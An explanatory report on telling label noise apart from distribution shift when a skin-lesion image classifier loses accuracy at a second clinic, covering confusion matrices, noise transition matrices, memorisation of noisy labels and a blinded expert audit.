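# Label noise or distribution shift: finding the cause of an image classifier's errors

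## What can be behind a classifier's mistake?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph of a skin lesion as "benign" or "malignant". Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They gather labeled images, called the training set, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal parameters until its outputs match most of the labels. They keep a second set of labeled images, the test set, out of training, and report accuracy as the share of test images for which the classifier's output matches the label. Often they also hold back a validation set to help decide when to stop training.

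Test accuracy is a good guide to later performance only if the test labels are right and the test images resemble those the classifier will be used on. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, argue that the second condition often fails in medicine because hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and procedures. They add that images from real use arrive without labels, so nobody can simply measure the accuracy again.

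### What a count of errors compares

Every classification involves four quantities. X is the image, and the true class, Y, is what it shows, whether or not anyone knows it. The recorded label, Ỹ, is the class written in the dataset, and the prediction, Ŷ, is the class the model outputs for X. Accuracy measures how often Ŷ matches Ỹ, regardless of Y. With two classes, if the prediction and label disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and if they agree, either both are right or both are wrong.

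A classifier can match the labels far more often than it is correct. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best recorded accuracy on that collection is 98.8%. If the test set has about the same share of wrong labels as the whole collection, a model with that score must have repeated the wrong label on roughly 9% of the test documents.

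In medicine, even specialists often disagree about the true class. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of bone marrow samples, on which expert readers disagree often enough to change some diagnoses. A model that reaches 94% accuracy against one reader's labels has learned how that reader applies the standard, and its accuracy about the patients' actual condition may differ from 94%.

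### Three steps that produce a labelled image

Castro and colleagues approach the problem by looking at the causal relationship between images and labels. A biopsy result stands in for the presence of cancer, and the cancer causes the lesion's appearance, so the class causes the image. When a doctor labels a picture "suspicious" just by looking at it, the image causes the label, so editing the picture beforehand could change the label.

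For the biopsy case, the data arise in three steps. A patient comes in with a lesion of some true class, with probability P(Y). Someone photographs it, and the picture that results has probability P(X|Y). Finally, someone records a label, with probability P(Ỹ|Y). If errors in recording depend only on the true class, the three multiply:

P(Y, X, Ỹ) = P(Y) · P(X|Y) · P(Ỹ|Y)

Each factor can differ between domains, which are sources of data with their own conditions, such as hospitals, cameras or time periods. Any such difference between a model's training data and the data it is now used on is a distribution shift.

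- **P(Y) changes.** This is prevalence shift: the classes occur in different proportions, for instance because one clinic receives the suspicious cases from all the others.
- **P(X|Y) changes because of the equipment.** This is acquisition shift: the same true state looks different in the image owing to lighting, camera, scanner or processing.
- **P(Ỹ|Y) is imperfect, or differs between domains.** Recorded labels that differ from the true class are label noise. If the same true state tends to receive different labels in two domains, there is annotation shift. Two clinics that miss the same share of melanomas both have label noise, but no annotation shift between them.

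Castro and colleagues themselves define annotation shift as a change in P(Y|X), with one symbol for both the true class and the label. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, separates the two, and the terminology here follows that separation. The reason is visible in the algebra. What an observer can estimate from a dataset is the relation between images and recorded labels, and under the three-step account this is

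P(Ỹ=j | X) = Σᵢ P(Ỹ=j | Y=i) · P(Y=i | X), where P(Y=i | X) is proportional to P(X | Y=i) · P(Y=i).

Because all three steps appear on the right-hand side, a new scanner or a new mix of patients can alter the observable relation even when every doctor labels exactly as before. Ianatchkova's example is a radiologist who receives images from another institution and seems to have changed grading policy, when only the look of the same disease has changed. The drawback of the cleaner definition is that Y is usually unknown, so nobody can measure annotation shift directly without a reference label, meaning a label from a more trustworthy source such as a biopsy or an expert panel. Even biopsies are an imperfect reference, as Castro and colleagues note, because doctors take them only from lesions that already look suspicious, which makes the biopsied cases a biased sample of all pigmented lesions.

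### Different patients, rare cases and unanswerable images

P(X|Y) can also change because the patients differ, even if the camera and lamps stay the same. To separate this from a change in equipment, Castro and colleagues insert the patient's actual anatomy, Z, between class and image. Acquisition shift is then a change in P(X|Z), while manifestation shift is a change in P(Z|Y), which occurs when a disease takes a different physical form in the new population. A subpopulation change, such as more women, older patients or more people with darker skin, may affect the anatomy, the prevalence or both. It need not hurt a model whose training data covered such patients well, but there is no guarantee that the model will work on types of patients missing from that data.

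Some mistakes occur on cases that are valid but rare. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) distinguish three kinds of difficult training example: those with a wrong label, those from outside the intended kind of data, and atypical ones, which belong to the intended kind but seldom occur. A melanoma with almost no pigment would be atypical. Seedat and colleagues advise against routinely discarding atypical examples, and a developer may need to collect more of them.

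Other images do not contain enough information for anyone to classify them reliably. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) sorted skin cases by how far a panel of dermatologists agreed and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the top three guesses. In one of the two clinical settings, the AI system scored 82% on cases where the panel was unanimous and 63% where it disagreed completely. Dermatologists' scores fell further, from 92% to 62%. The panel disagreed completely on about two fifths of the cases in that setting. If the panel's opinions also served as the answer key, part of the drop is due to errors in the key, which is least reliable on these cases.

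An image that models keep getting wrong may have a wrong label, show a rare case or be ambiguous. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the mix of these causes in ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. By the more thorough relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, but the share rises to 61% among the images that all 66 tested classifiers get wrong. Only 11% of those images are correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model named anything present. Persistent failure is therefore a reason to suspect the label, but it cannot show whether a particular image is mislabelled.

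### Kinds of label noise

Each entry T_ij of the noise transition matrix T is the probability P(Ỹ=j|Y=i) that an item of true class i is recorded as class j. Researchers distinguish three kinds of noise by what T may depend on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the standard definitions.

Under random (or symmetric) noise, every label has the same probability δ of being flipped, and each wrong class is equally likely. With K classes, the transition matrix T has 1 − δ on the diagonal and δ/(K − 1) everywhere else.

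Under class-dependent noise, the entries can differ from row to row, but all images of one class have the same probability of receiving each label. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at the same rate whatever the background or angle. The overall share of wrong labels then depends on how common each class is. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors record 20% of malignant lesions as benign and 2% of benign lesions as malignant. The share of wrong labels is 3.8% if 10% of lesions are malignant and 9.2% if 40% are, even though the doctors' error rates for each class are the same.

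With image-dependent noise (called "instance-dependent" in the literature), the probability of a labeling error varies with the picture, so P(Ỹ|X, Y) replaces the single matrix. Medical diagnosis is the usual example, since doctors err more on difficult images. Islam and colleagues produced such noise by degrading clean images and having a pool of classifiers, acting as annotators, label them. As they lowered the contrast of a dog photograph, the fur and snout disappeared but the silhouette remained, and "cat" became the plausible answer. The annotators were simulated, but the mechanism matters in any clinic with poor lighting, because a dim photograph that misleads the model may also have misled the person who labeled it.

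### Damage to the model and damage to the measurement

A model learns errors from wrong labels in its training set. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) deliberately mislabeled training images in PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, and tested networks trained on them with standard methods. The table gives the networks' best accuracy during training and their accuracy at the end.

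| Noise in the training labels | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| Random, 50% | 93.8% | 52.3% |
| Image-dependent, 20% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Image-dependent, 50% | 76.6% | 56.5% |

The networks first learned the real pattern and later memorised the false labels. Stopping training in time would have avoided nearly all the damage from random noise, even at a 50% noise level, but not the damage from heavy image-dependent noise. This is presumably because label errors that depend on how an image looks form a pattern of their own.

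Label noise can also make a model less accurate on one group of patients. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy and compared the resulting models with models trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell for the mislabelled group when the model could easily identify a patient's group from the image, as with chest X-rays. When it could not, accuracy for that group fell little, because the model applied to it what it had learned from the correctly labelled group.

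Wrong labels in the test set distort a model's score without changing the model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. They therefore distinguish original accuracy, measured against the recorded labels, from corrected accuracy, measured after people have fixed the labels they could. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) shows how large the distortion can be in an experiment on numerical data rather than images. It compares a model trained on uncleaned data, 15% of it wrong, with one trained on cleaned data. Cleaning reduced the true average error by 22%. On uncleaned test data, both models' measured errors were nearly twice as large, and the measured reduction was only 16%.

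The same annotators often label both the training and test sets, so a model that learns their systematic mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. Northcutt and colleagues found this effect most in large models, which scored higher than smaller ones against the faulty labels but lower once people had corrected them.

### Two clinics, one fall in accuracy

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A hospital trains a classifier on photographs from clinic A, where the lamps are bright and most patients have lighter skin. It then uses the classifier at clinic B, where staff often take dim photographs with a phone and more patients have darker skin. The classifier's predictions match the recorded labels on 90% of the test images at A and 80% at B.

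The situation is realistic. In *DermAI*, Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on public datasets did not generalize to the team's own smartphone photographs of varied skin tones, and that further training on local images helped. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports that AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin and that results were weakest in smartphone settings. AUROC measures how well a model ranks malignant cases above benign ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

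Different events could cause the invented ten-point fall. Suppose that A's labels are perfect and the model is right on 90% of images at both clinics. If B's staff record the wrong class for 12.5% of lesions, independently of the model's mistakes, agreement at B is 80% even though the model is as accurate there as at A. Alternatively, suppose that all labels are perfect and the model recognises 95% of benign and 70% of malignant lesions at both clinics. It then scores 90% at A if 20% of the lesions there are malignant, and 80% at B if 60% are. A third possibility is that the mix of cases is the same, but half of B's photographs are dim, and the model is right on 90% of the bright ones and only 70% of the dim ones. All three explanations give the same totals. Jones and Glocker point out that, for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well.

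| Possible cause | What would be the case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels at B | The model works as before; B's records are less reliable | Check labels against biopsies or a panel, correct the test set, leave the model alone |
| Annotation shift | B's doctors draw the line between benign and malignant elsewhere | Agree on one standard and relabel the affected cases |
| Wrong training labels at A | The model learned mistakes that weigh more on B's patients | Correct the training labels and retrain |
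| Prevalence shift | B sees more of the class the model handles badly | Reweight the training cases or recalibrate the outputs |
| Acquisition shift | Dim light hides features the model needs | Improve the lighting, standardise the images, or train on dim ones |
| Subpopulation change | The training set holds too few patients like B's | Collect reliably labelled images of such patients |
| Ambiguous images | Many photographs do not contain the answer | Take a better photograph or a biopsy |

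Several rows may apply at once. Clinic B has both dimmer photographs and patients with darker skin, so comparing the two totals cannot separate the effects of lighting and skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin examination by magnifying lens, also finds it hard to tell whether reported differences between skin tones come from pigmentation, the mix of lesions, the body site, the way the images were taken or the choice of patients. The effects of different causes may not add up, either. Larson and Leach point out that when several defects occur in the same documents, nobody can correct them one at a time, and their effects on accuracy do not simply sum. Methods exist for dividing a drop in accuracy among its causes, but they need more information than two percentages.

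Correcting for the wrong cause can make a classifier worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for prevalence when the images have changed may badly degrade a model's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies. This could happen at clinic B if dim light makes malignant lesions look harmless and the model outputs "benign" more often. An automatic correction would then lower every estimated probability of malignancy further, as if cancer were rarer at B, and the clinic would miss more cancers than before. The opposite mistake is to standardise the brightness of the images when the mix of cases has changed, which leaves the problem uncorrected.

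Retraining on clinic B's own labels makes sense if the images have changed, but it is harmful if those labels are wrong, because the model will learn to copy them. Rebalancing the training set between groups does not always close a performance gap. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), unbalanced training data accounted for most of the difference in performance between the sexes, but the difference between age groups remained after balancing. Deleting the dim photographs from the data would raise the score at once, but Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018) allows this only if such images will not occur in later use, and clinic B receives them every day.

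## What does a confusion matrix reveal about the cause?

The 80% agreement at clinic B is a single number, and most practitioners begin by breaking such a number up by class. A confusion matrix does this by counting how often each label occurs together with each prediction. Here the rows are recorded labels and the columns are predictions. Many authors and software packages swap the two, so it is worth checking before reading one. Suppose that clinic B's test set has 1,000 photographs and gives these invented counts:

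| Recorded label | Predicted malignant | Predicted benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Benign | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The label and prediction agree for the 800 images on the diagonal. The other two cells count the disagreements in each direction, and here the two counts are equal.

### Rows, columns and the mix of cases

Raw counts mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose a test set has 900 benign and 100 malignant lesions, and the model misclassifies 90 of the benign ones and 50 of the malignant ones. The benign class has more errors, but its error rate is only 10%, compared with 50% for the malignant class. Practitioners therefore normalise by row, dividing each cell by its row total to get the share of each class that received each prediction. If the labels are right, the two diagonal rates are the model's sensitivity (the share of malignant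 lesions it finds) and its specificity (the share of benign lesions it clears). Both are 80% in clinic B's table.

Dividing by column totals gives precision, for example the share of "malignant" predictions that are correct. Precision depends on the mix of cases, so it can change even when the row rates don't. If both row rates stay at 80% but only 100 of the 1,000 lesions are malignant, the model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 benign ones. Precision then falls from 80% (400 of 500) to 31% (80 of 260).

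Row rates are therefore the first thing to check for prevalence shift. If they are the same at both clinics and only accuracy or precision has changed, the mix of cases is enough to explain the change. Rates based on few images are imprecise, though. A model that recognises 16 of 20 melanomas has a row rate of 80%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 58% to 92%. The comparison also assumes that the labels are right, because they determine which row each image is counted in.

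### Three common patterns

The pattern of errors is more informative with more than two classes, so this section uses a hypothetical version of the classifier that names the type of lesion.

In one common pattern, the model confuses two similar classes mostly in one direction. For example, many images in the melanoma row fall in the "mole" column, but few in the mole row fall in the "melanoma" column. The model may be missing melanomas, perhaps because dim light hides the uneven colour that sets them apart, or because doctors recorded some melanomas as moles in the training data. It is also possible that the model is right and the test labels are wrong. If someone records a mole as a melanoma and the model correctly calls it a mole, the image lands in the same cell as a missed melanoma, so the matrix can't distinguish the two errors. Researchers also imitate mix-ups between similar classes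 when they want realistic label noise. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, for example, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) relabelled some deer as horses and some trucks as automobiles.

Errors may instead spread over all the classes. Clerical mistakes in the test labels would cause this, as would a spreadsheet whose rows no longer line up with the image files, too little training data, or photographs too blurred for anyone to classify.

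Sometimes nearly all predictions fall into one column. This can happen when one class dominates the training set, because the model predicts that class whenever the evidence in an image is weak. A processing fault can also cause it, for instance if clinic B's software scales the colours differently and the model can no longer tell the photographs apart. Overall accuracy may hide the problem. If 95% of lesions are benign, a model that classifies every lesion as benign is 95% accurate but detects no cancer. Here the matrix does help to some extent to distinguish labelling faults from prediction faults, because a labelling fault, such as recording software that fills in "benign" by default, would concentrate the images in one row instead.

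### One table, several explanations

The rows of clinic B's table are recorded labels, so its row rates mix the model's mistakes with the labellers'. The two kinds of mistake combine in a simple way if they are independent given the true class, meaning that among truly malignant lesions the model is equally likely to fail on mislabelled and correctly labelled ones, and likewise among benign lesions.

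Let π_i be the share of images whose true class is i, and C_ik the probability that the model predicts k for an image of true class i. C is the row-normalised confusion matrix that a perfect answer key would give. To find how often label j occurs with prediction k, add up the contributions of all the true classes:

P(Ỹ=j, Ŷ=k) = Σᵢ P(Y=i) · P(Ỹ=j, Ŷ=k | Y=i)

Independence splits the last factor into T_ij · C_ik, where T is the noise transition matrix. Writing M for the observed table, with each cell as a share of all images, this gives

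M_jk = Σᵢ T_ij · π_i · C_ik, or in matrix form **M = Tᵀ diag(π) C**

Here diag(π) is the diagonal matrix of class proportions. The product diag(π) C is the table we would get with correct labels, and multiplying it by Tᵀ moves some of the images into the wrong rows. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers wrote the noisy confusion matrix as the product of the clean one and the noise matrix.

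At clinic B, M has 0.4 in both diagonal cells and 0.1 in the other two. Suppose that half the lesions are truly malignant and that errors are equally common in both directions. At least three explanations then fit the table exactly:

| Explanation | Wrong labels | Wrong predictions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0% | 20% | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Perfect model | 20% | 0% | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
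| Both err equally | 11.3% | 11.3% | 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.8 |

The figure of 11.3% is the error rate e that gives 80% agreement if the labels and the model share the same rate. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.8, or e² − e + 0.1 = 0. The smaller solution is e = (1 − √0.6)/2 ≈ 0.113. At this rate, both are right on about 394 of the 500 truly malignant lesions, only the label is wrong on 50, only the model is wrong on 50, and both are wrong on 6. The benign lesions divide in the same way. The cell for the label "malignant" and the prediction "benign" therefore contains 50 malignant lesions that the model missed and 50 benign ones that staff mislabelled, which add up to the observed 100.

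Many explanations between the ones in the table also fit the counts. If a share a of the labels is wrong, the share of wrong predictions must be b = (0.2 − a)/(1 − 2a), so 5% wrong labels go with 16.7% wrong predictions, and 15% with 7.1%. The errors need not be symmetric either. The counts are also 400, 100, 100 and 400 if only 40% of the lesions are malignant, staff record one benign lesion in six as malignant and never the reverse, and the model recognises 95% of malignant and 80% of benign lesions. A two-by-two table of shares has three independent numbers, while π, T and C together have five unknowns. With ten classes, there are 99 independent numbers and 189 unknowns.

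If the independence assumption holds, the table does limit how often the labels and the model can be wrong. Chen and colleagues (2020) prove that if images of every class receive the correct label more often than any other, no classifier can agree with the recorded labels more often than those labels are right. At 80% agreement, at most 20% of clinic B's labels can be wrong. If the model also gives the correct answer more often than any other for each class, the same argument with the roles reversed shows that its true accuracy is at least 80%. Independent label errors can therefore make such a model look less accurate than it is, but not more accurate.

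A second table would help if it came from patients with a different share of malignant lesions and the error rates stayed the same. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. If the labels are perfect and the model is wrong 20% of the time, 20 images are labeled "malignant" but predicted "benign", and 180 are labeled "benign" but predicted "malignant". If the model is perfect and 20% of the labels are wrong, these counts are swapped. Such a group of patients is hard to find, because selecting by age or referring doctor changes the mix of cases but may also change how hard the lesions are to classify.

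### When labels and model fail on the same images

Independence follows if the recorded label depends on the image only through its true class, as it does under random and class-dependent noise. Chen and colleagues (2020) show that nothing computed from the image alone, including the prediction, then carries information about which labels are wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested this on small networks trained to read handwritten digits. They measured how much the predictions revealed about the noisy labels beyond what the true class reveals. This amount stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn noise. It rose on the training images as the networks memorised the false labels, so the identity should not be applied to a model's own training set. Because the researchers added the noise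 themselves, at random within each class, their result confirms the algebra but does not show whether doctors' errors behave this way.

Often they will not, since a dim photograph can mislead both the doctor and the model. The two sets of errors then overlap more than chance would produce, and the identity fails. With two classes, if a share a of the labels is wrong, a share b of the predictions is wrong, and both are wrong on a share r of the images, then

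disagreement = a + b − 2r

Suppose 20% of the labels and 20% of the predictions are wrong (a = b = 20%). If the errors are independent, r is 4% and the observed agreement is 68%. If the errors never coincide, agreement is 60%. If they fall on exactly the same images, agreement is 100%, and the confusion matrix shows no errors even though the model is wrong about one in five patients. Clinic B's table would also appear at these error rates if half of the errors coincided.

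A 20% disagreement between labels and predictions also fits 40% wrong labels and 40% wrong predictions, if both give the same wrong class on 30% of the images. True accuracy is therefore no longer guaranteed to be at least 80%. We can conclude only that the two error rates add up to at least 20% and differ by no more than 20 percentage points. Such overlap occurs in practice. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, the large models scored well against faulty labels and less well against corrected ones.

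### How training labels leave an imprint

The identity treats C as given, but C may itself result from label noise in the training data. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* that a network with enough capacity to fit all its noisy labels ends up with C = T on new images. If doctors recorded 20% of the melanomas in the training set as benign, the trained model will classify 20% of new melanomas as benign.

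An example by Chen and colleagues (2020) shows how repeated inputs can help a model overcome wrong labels. There are only eight different inputs, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. A model trained on each input once can fit every label, including the wrong ones, so it is right on 75% of inputs. With 32 training examples, most inputs have several conflicting labels, so the model can't fit them all. The best it can do is choose the most frequent label for each input, which in this example is always correct. Photographs never repeat exactly, but a flexible network can fit a small region around each mislabelled picture and give new pictures in that region the wrong class.

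If the test labels contain the same noise, agreement is lower still. For an image of true class i, prediction and label both equal j with probability T_ij × T_ij, so the expected agreement for that class is the sum of the squared entries in row i of T. Under random noise at rate ε with K classes, this is

(1 − ε)² + ε²/(K − 1)

For ε = 0.2 and K = 10, the formula gives 0.64 + 0.04/9 = 0.644. The same network scores 80% on clean labels and 64.4% on equally noisy ones, while a network that had learned the true classes perfectly would score 100% and 80%. With two classes the formula reduces to (1 − ε)² + ε², the equation used to get the 11.3% above. The third explanation for clinic B therefore also fits a case in which both clinics mislabelled 11.3% of lesions at random and the model copied all of clinic A's mistakes.

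Full copying can also hide one-way noise. Suppose that staff at both clinics record 20% of malignant lesions as benign and make no other mistakes, and that the model learns to make the same mistake at the same rate. With 500 lesions of each class, 320 have "malignant" as both label and prediction, 80 have it only as the label, 80 only as the prediction, and 520 as neither. The two off-diagonal counts are equal, even though every mistake by the staff or the model is a malignant lesion called benign. In general, if C = T and the test labels have the same T, then M = Tᵀ diag(π) T, which is symmetric for any T.

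To test the claim, Chen and colleagues (2019) corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a 110-layer network on half the data and tested it on the rest. Its confusion matrix closely matched T with 70% random noise and in several other settings. Measured accuracy was sometimes slightly below the prediction, as expected, since the network would make some errors even with clean labels. The network's fit to its training labels agrees less well with the theory, because it matched only 58% of them at 70% noise. Chen and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips the training images.

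Later results suggest that the size of the imprint depends heavily on how the network is trained. The following table compares these results with the accuracy expected on clean test labels if C = T. The first four rows come from Chen and colleagues (2020), who trained another large network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Random noise | Predicted by C = T | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 40% | 60% | 60.9% |
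| CIFAR-10, standard augmentation | 40% | 60% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, strong augmentation | 40% | 60% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, strong augmentation, stopped early | 40% | 60% | 90.1% |
| Handwritten digits (Baygorrea and Gomes) | every label wrong | 0% | 0.5% |

Without augmentation the prediction is almost exact, and it is also close for handwritten digits. Augmentation weakens the imprint, and early stopping removes most of it. Chen and colleagues (2020) chose the stopping point with a validation set as noisy as the training set. This works under class-dependent noise because the model that agrees most with the noisy labels also tends to be the most accurate. It would not protect clinic A from labeling mistakes that depend on how an image looks, because a model that had learned those mistakes would also score well on the validation set.

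Results from 2026 differ on how much early stopping matters. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), 18-layer networks eventually fitted nearly all their noisy CIFAR-10 labels, and were less accurate on clean images when more labels were noisy. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using a training set in which 20% of the images were cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks got worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars, but larger, deeper ones performed best after fitting every random label and deteriorated little afterwards.

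The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs themselves, so it does not seem to depend on cars looking little like cats. A network can evidently fit a false label without repeating the mistake on similar images. The test was milder than those on CIFAR-10, because a random choice between two labels is right half the time and only about 10% of the labels were wrong.

Stopping early also relies on the network learning the correct labels before the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order in arithmetic tasks, and a similar result on handwritten digits, when each training step used the whole dataset. Image classifiers usually train on small batches, so this may rarely matter.

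Many medical classifiers start from a network already trained on other images, and there is little evidence about these pretrained models. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of C with T for them in 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained network on a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors. Its accuracy was 69% at the best stopping point and 68% at the end of training, so late training did little harm, though the whole run was only ten passes through the data. For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that methods which adjust only a small part of a pretrained model usually withstand 20–60% label noise better than full retraining, apparently because they leave less room for memorising. It seems reasonable to treat C = T as the worst case for clinic A's model under class-dependent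 noise, and to expect the noise to show less in C if the hospital fine-tuned the model briefly.

### Estimating T without true labels

If the hospital knew T, it could use the identity to work out C and settle the question. It has plenty of photographs with recorded labels, and it might hope to estimate T from those. Under class-dependent noise, the earlier formula for the probability of a recorded label reads

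P(Ỹ=j | X) = Σᵢ T_ij · P(Y=i | X)

With enough data, we can learn the left-hand side, but the right-hand side has two unknown parts, and different pairs give the same result. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) show in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that no amount of data removes this ambiguity. If T is the product of two noise matrices U and V, the data look the same whether all of T is labelling error, or V describes the labelling errors and U describes the uncertainty in the images.

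In a hypothetical example, the probability of the label "malignant" ranges from 20% for the most harmless-looking lesions to 80% for the most suspicious. Three explanations could produce these figures. The lesions at both extremes might be clear cases, of which staff mislabel 20%. Staff might instead make no mistakes, and the true probability of malignancy might itself range from 20% to 80%. Or staff might mislabel 10% of lesions, and the true probability might range from 12.5% to 87.5%. No number of additional photographs labeled the same way would distinguish these possibilities.

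Anchor points remove the ambiguity. An anchor point is an image that certainly belongs to one class i, so P(Y=i | X) = 1. The other terms in the sum are zero, and row i of T gives the probability of each recorded label for that image. If the most suspicious lesions at clinic B are certainly malignant, and staff label 80% of them "malignant", then staff miss 20% of malignant lesions.

Anchor points are hard to use in practice. A photograph usually has only one recorded label, so a model has to estimate the probabilities for that image, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Dual T* (2020) shows that a network estimates the noisy label's probabilities less accurately than it would estimate those of the true class, because the noise is random and easy to overfit.

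Someone also has to find the anchor points. The usual approach is to take the image with the highest estimated probability of the label in question. *Dual T* describes this as proven to work for two classes but not for more. Zhang and colleagues avoid the search by assuming that anchor points exist somewhere in the data. They train the classifier and T together, favouring the solution in which the predicted classes are most distinct. In the example above, their method would choose the explanation with clear images and 20% wrong labels. If clinic B's photographs really are ambiguous, the method will wrongly attribute the ambiguity to labelling errors by the staff.

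*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, September 2026) introduces an estimator that replaces the single anchor image with a group. For each class i, it trains a selector on part of the data to accept only images that are very likely to have the label i. The selector must accept at least a set minimum share of all images. The estimator then applies the selector to the rest of the data and uses the proportions of recorded labels among the accepted images as its estimate of row i of T. Because it counts labels in a group, it doesn't need an accurate probability for any one image.

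The authors say that theirs is the first such estimator with a guarantee for a limited amount of data. If the selector accepts n images from data that played no part in training it, then with probability at least 1 − δ every entry in row i is off by no more than

(2/g) · (R + E) + √(2 ln(K/δ)/n)

The gap g is the probability that an image of class i is labeled i, minus the highest probability that an image of any other class is labeled i. R is the smallest share of wrong-class images that any selector could achieve while accepting enough images, and E is how far the trained selector falls short of the best one. Accepting fewer images usually lowers R, but it also lowers n and raises the second term.

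The guarantee is loose for a clinic. With two classes, 20% noise each way, 500 accepted images and δ = 0.05, the second term is 12 percentage points. If R + E is 2%, the first term adds nearly 7 more, which leaves the guarantee barely tight enough to distinguish 20% noise from none. The bound for the simpler of the two practical algorithms, which accepts every image above a score threshold, has a much larger constant, so with two classes it guarantees nothing until the selector accepts about 17,000 images. The clinic also can't calculate R from the noisy data, because R depends on the true classes. If no group of images is purely malignant, a bias remains however much data the clinic collects.

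In practice the errors were much smaller than the bound. With 20% artificial noise, the average error per entry on handwritten digits was 0.004 for the better of the two new algorithms and 0.010 for the anchor-point method. On printed letters, the errors were 0.005 and 0.044. The advantage disappeared on satellite data with a simple linear classifier, where the new algorithms' errors were 0.068 and 0.085 and the anchor-point method's was 0.067. De Juan and colleagues also warn that rare classes, which in most clinics include melanoma, may cause problems.

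All these methods assume that the noise depends only on the class. de Juan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this assumption worked well even when it was not strictly true. In the medical benchmark by Ma and colleagues, however, methods that estimate T did much worse under image-dependent noise than under random noise, and under random noise their estimates deteriorated once more than half the labels were wrong. The selective estimator will probably make clinic B's labels look better than they are, because it counts labels on the clearest images, which doctors are least likely to get wrong.

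A small error in T greatly affects the diagnosis. Suppose an estimator gives an estimate of 10% for clinic B's label noise, equally in both directions. The identity then gives a model error of 12.5%. If the noise estimate could be off by up to five percentage points either way, the model error could be anywhere from 7.1% to 16.7%. To narrow that range, the hospital needs reference labels for at least a sample of the images.

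## How can one tell whether the test labels are wrong?

To limit the cost of expert time, the hospital can get reference labels for a sample of clinic B's 1,000 test photographs and compare these with both the recorded labels and the predictions. The value of the result depends mostly on how the hospital draws the sample.

### The audit step by step

1. Divide the test set into photographs where the label and prediction agree (800 at clinic B) and photographs where they disagree (200).
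2. Draw some photographs at random from each group.
3. Shuffle them and remove the recorded label, the prediction and any sign of which group each came from.
4. Have several experts classify each photograph separately and settle their differences, or use a stronger measurement such as a biopsy.
5. Weight each group's results by its share of the test set.

Hiding the answers stops the panel from going along with one of them. Showing both answers without saying whose they are would still reveal which photographs are disputed, so it is safest to show only the photograph.

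The hospital can generalise from the sample because the photographs were chosen at random. Suppose the panel finds the model right on 138 of 200 audited photographs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the checked cases alone give no certainty about the rest. The model could be right on anywhere from 138 to 938 of the 1,000 photographs, and only the random draw makes the extremes implausible.

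Here are invented results for clinic B, with 100 photographs from each group:

| Group | Share of test set | Only the label wrong | Only the model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 20% | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Agreements | 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Scaling up gives

label error = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 9.6%

true model accuracy = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 86.4%

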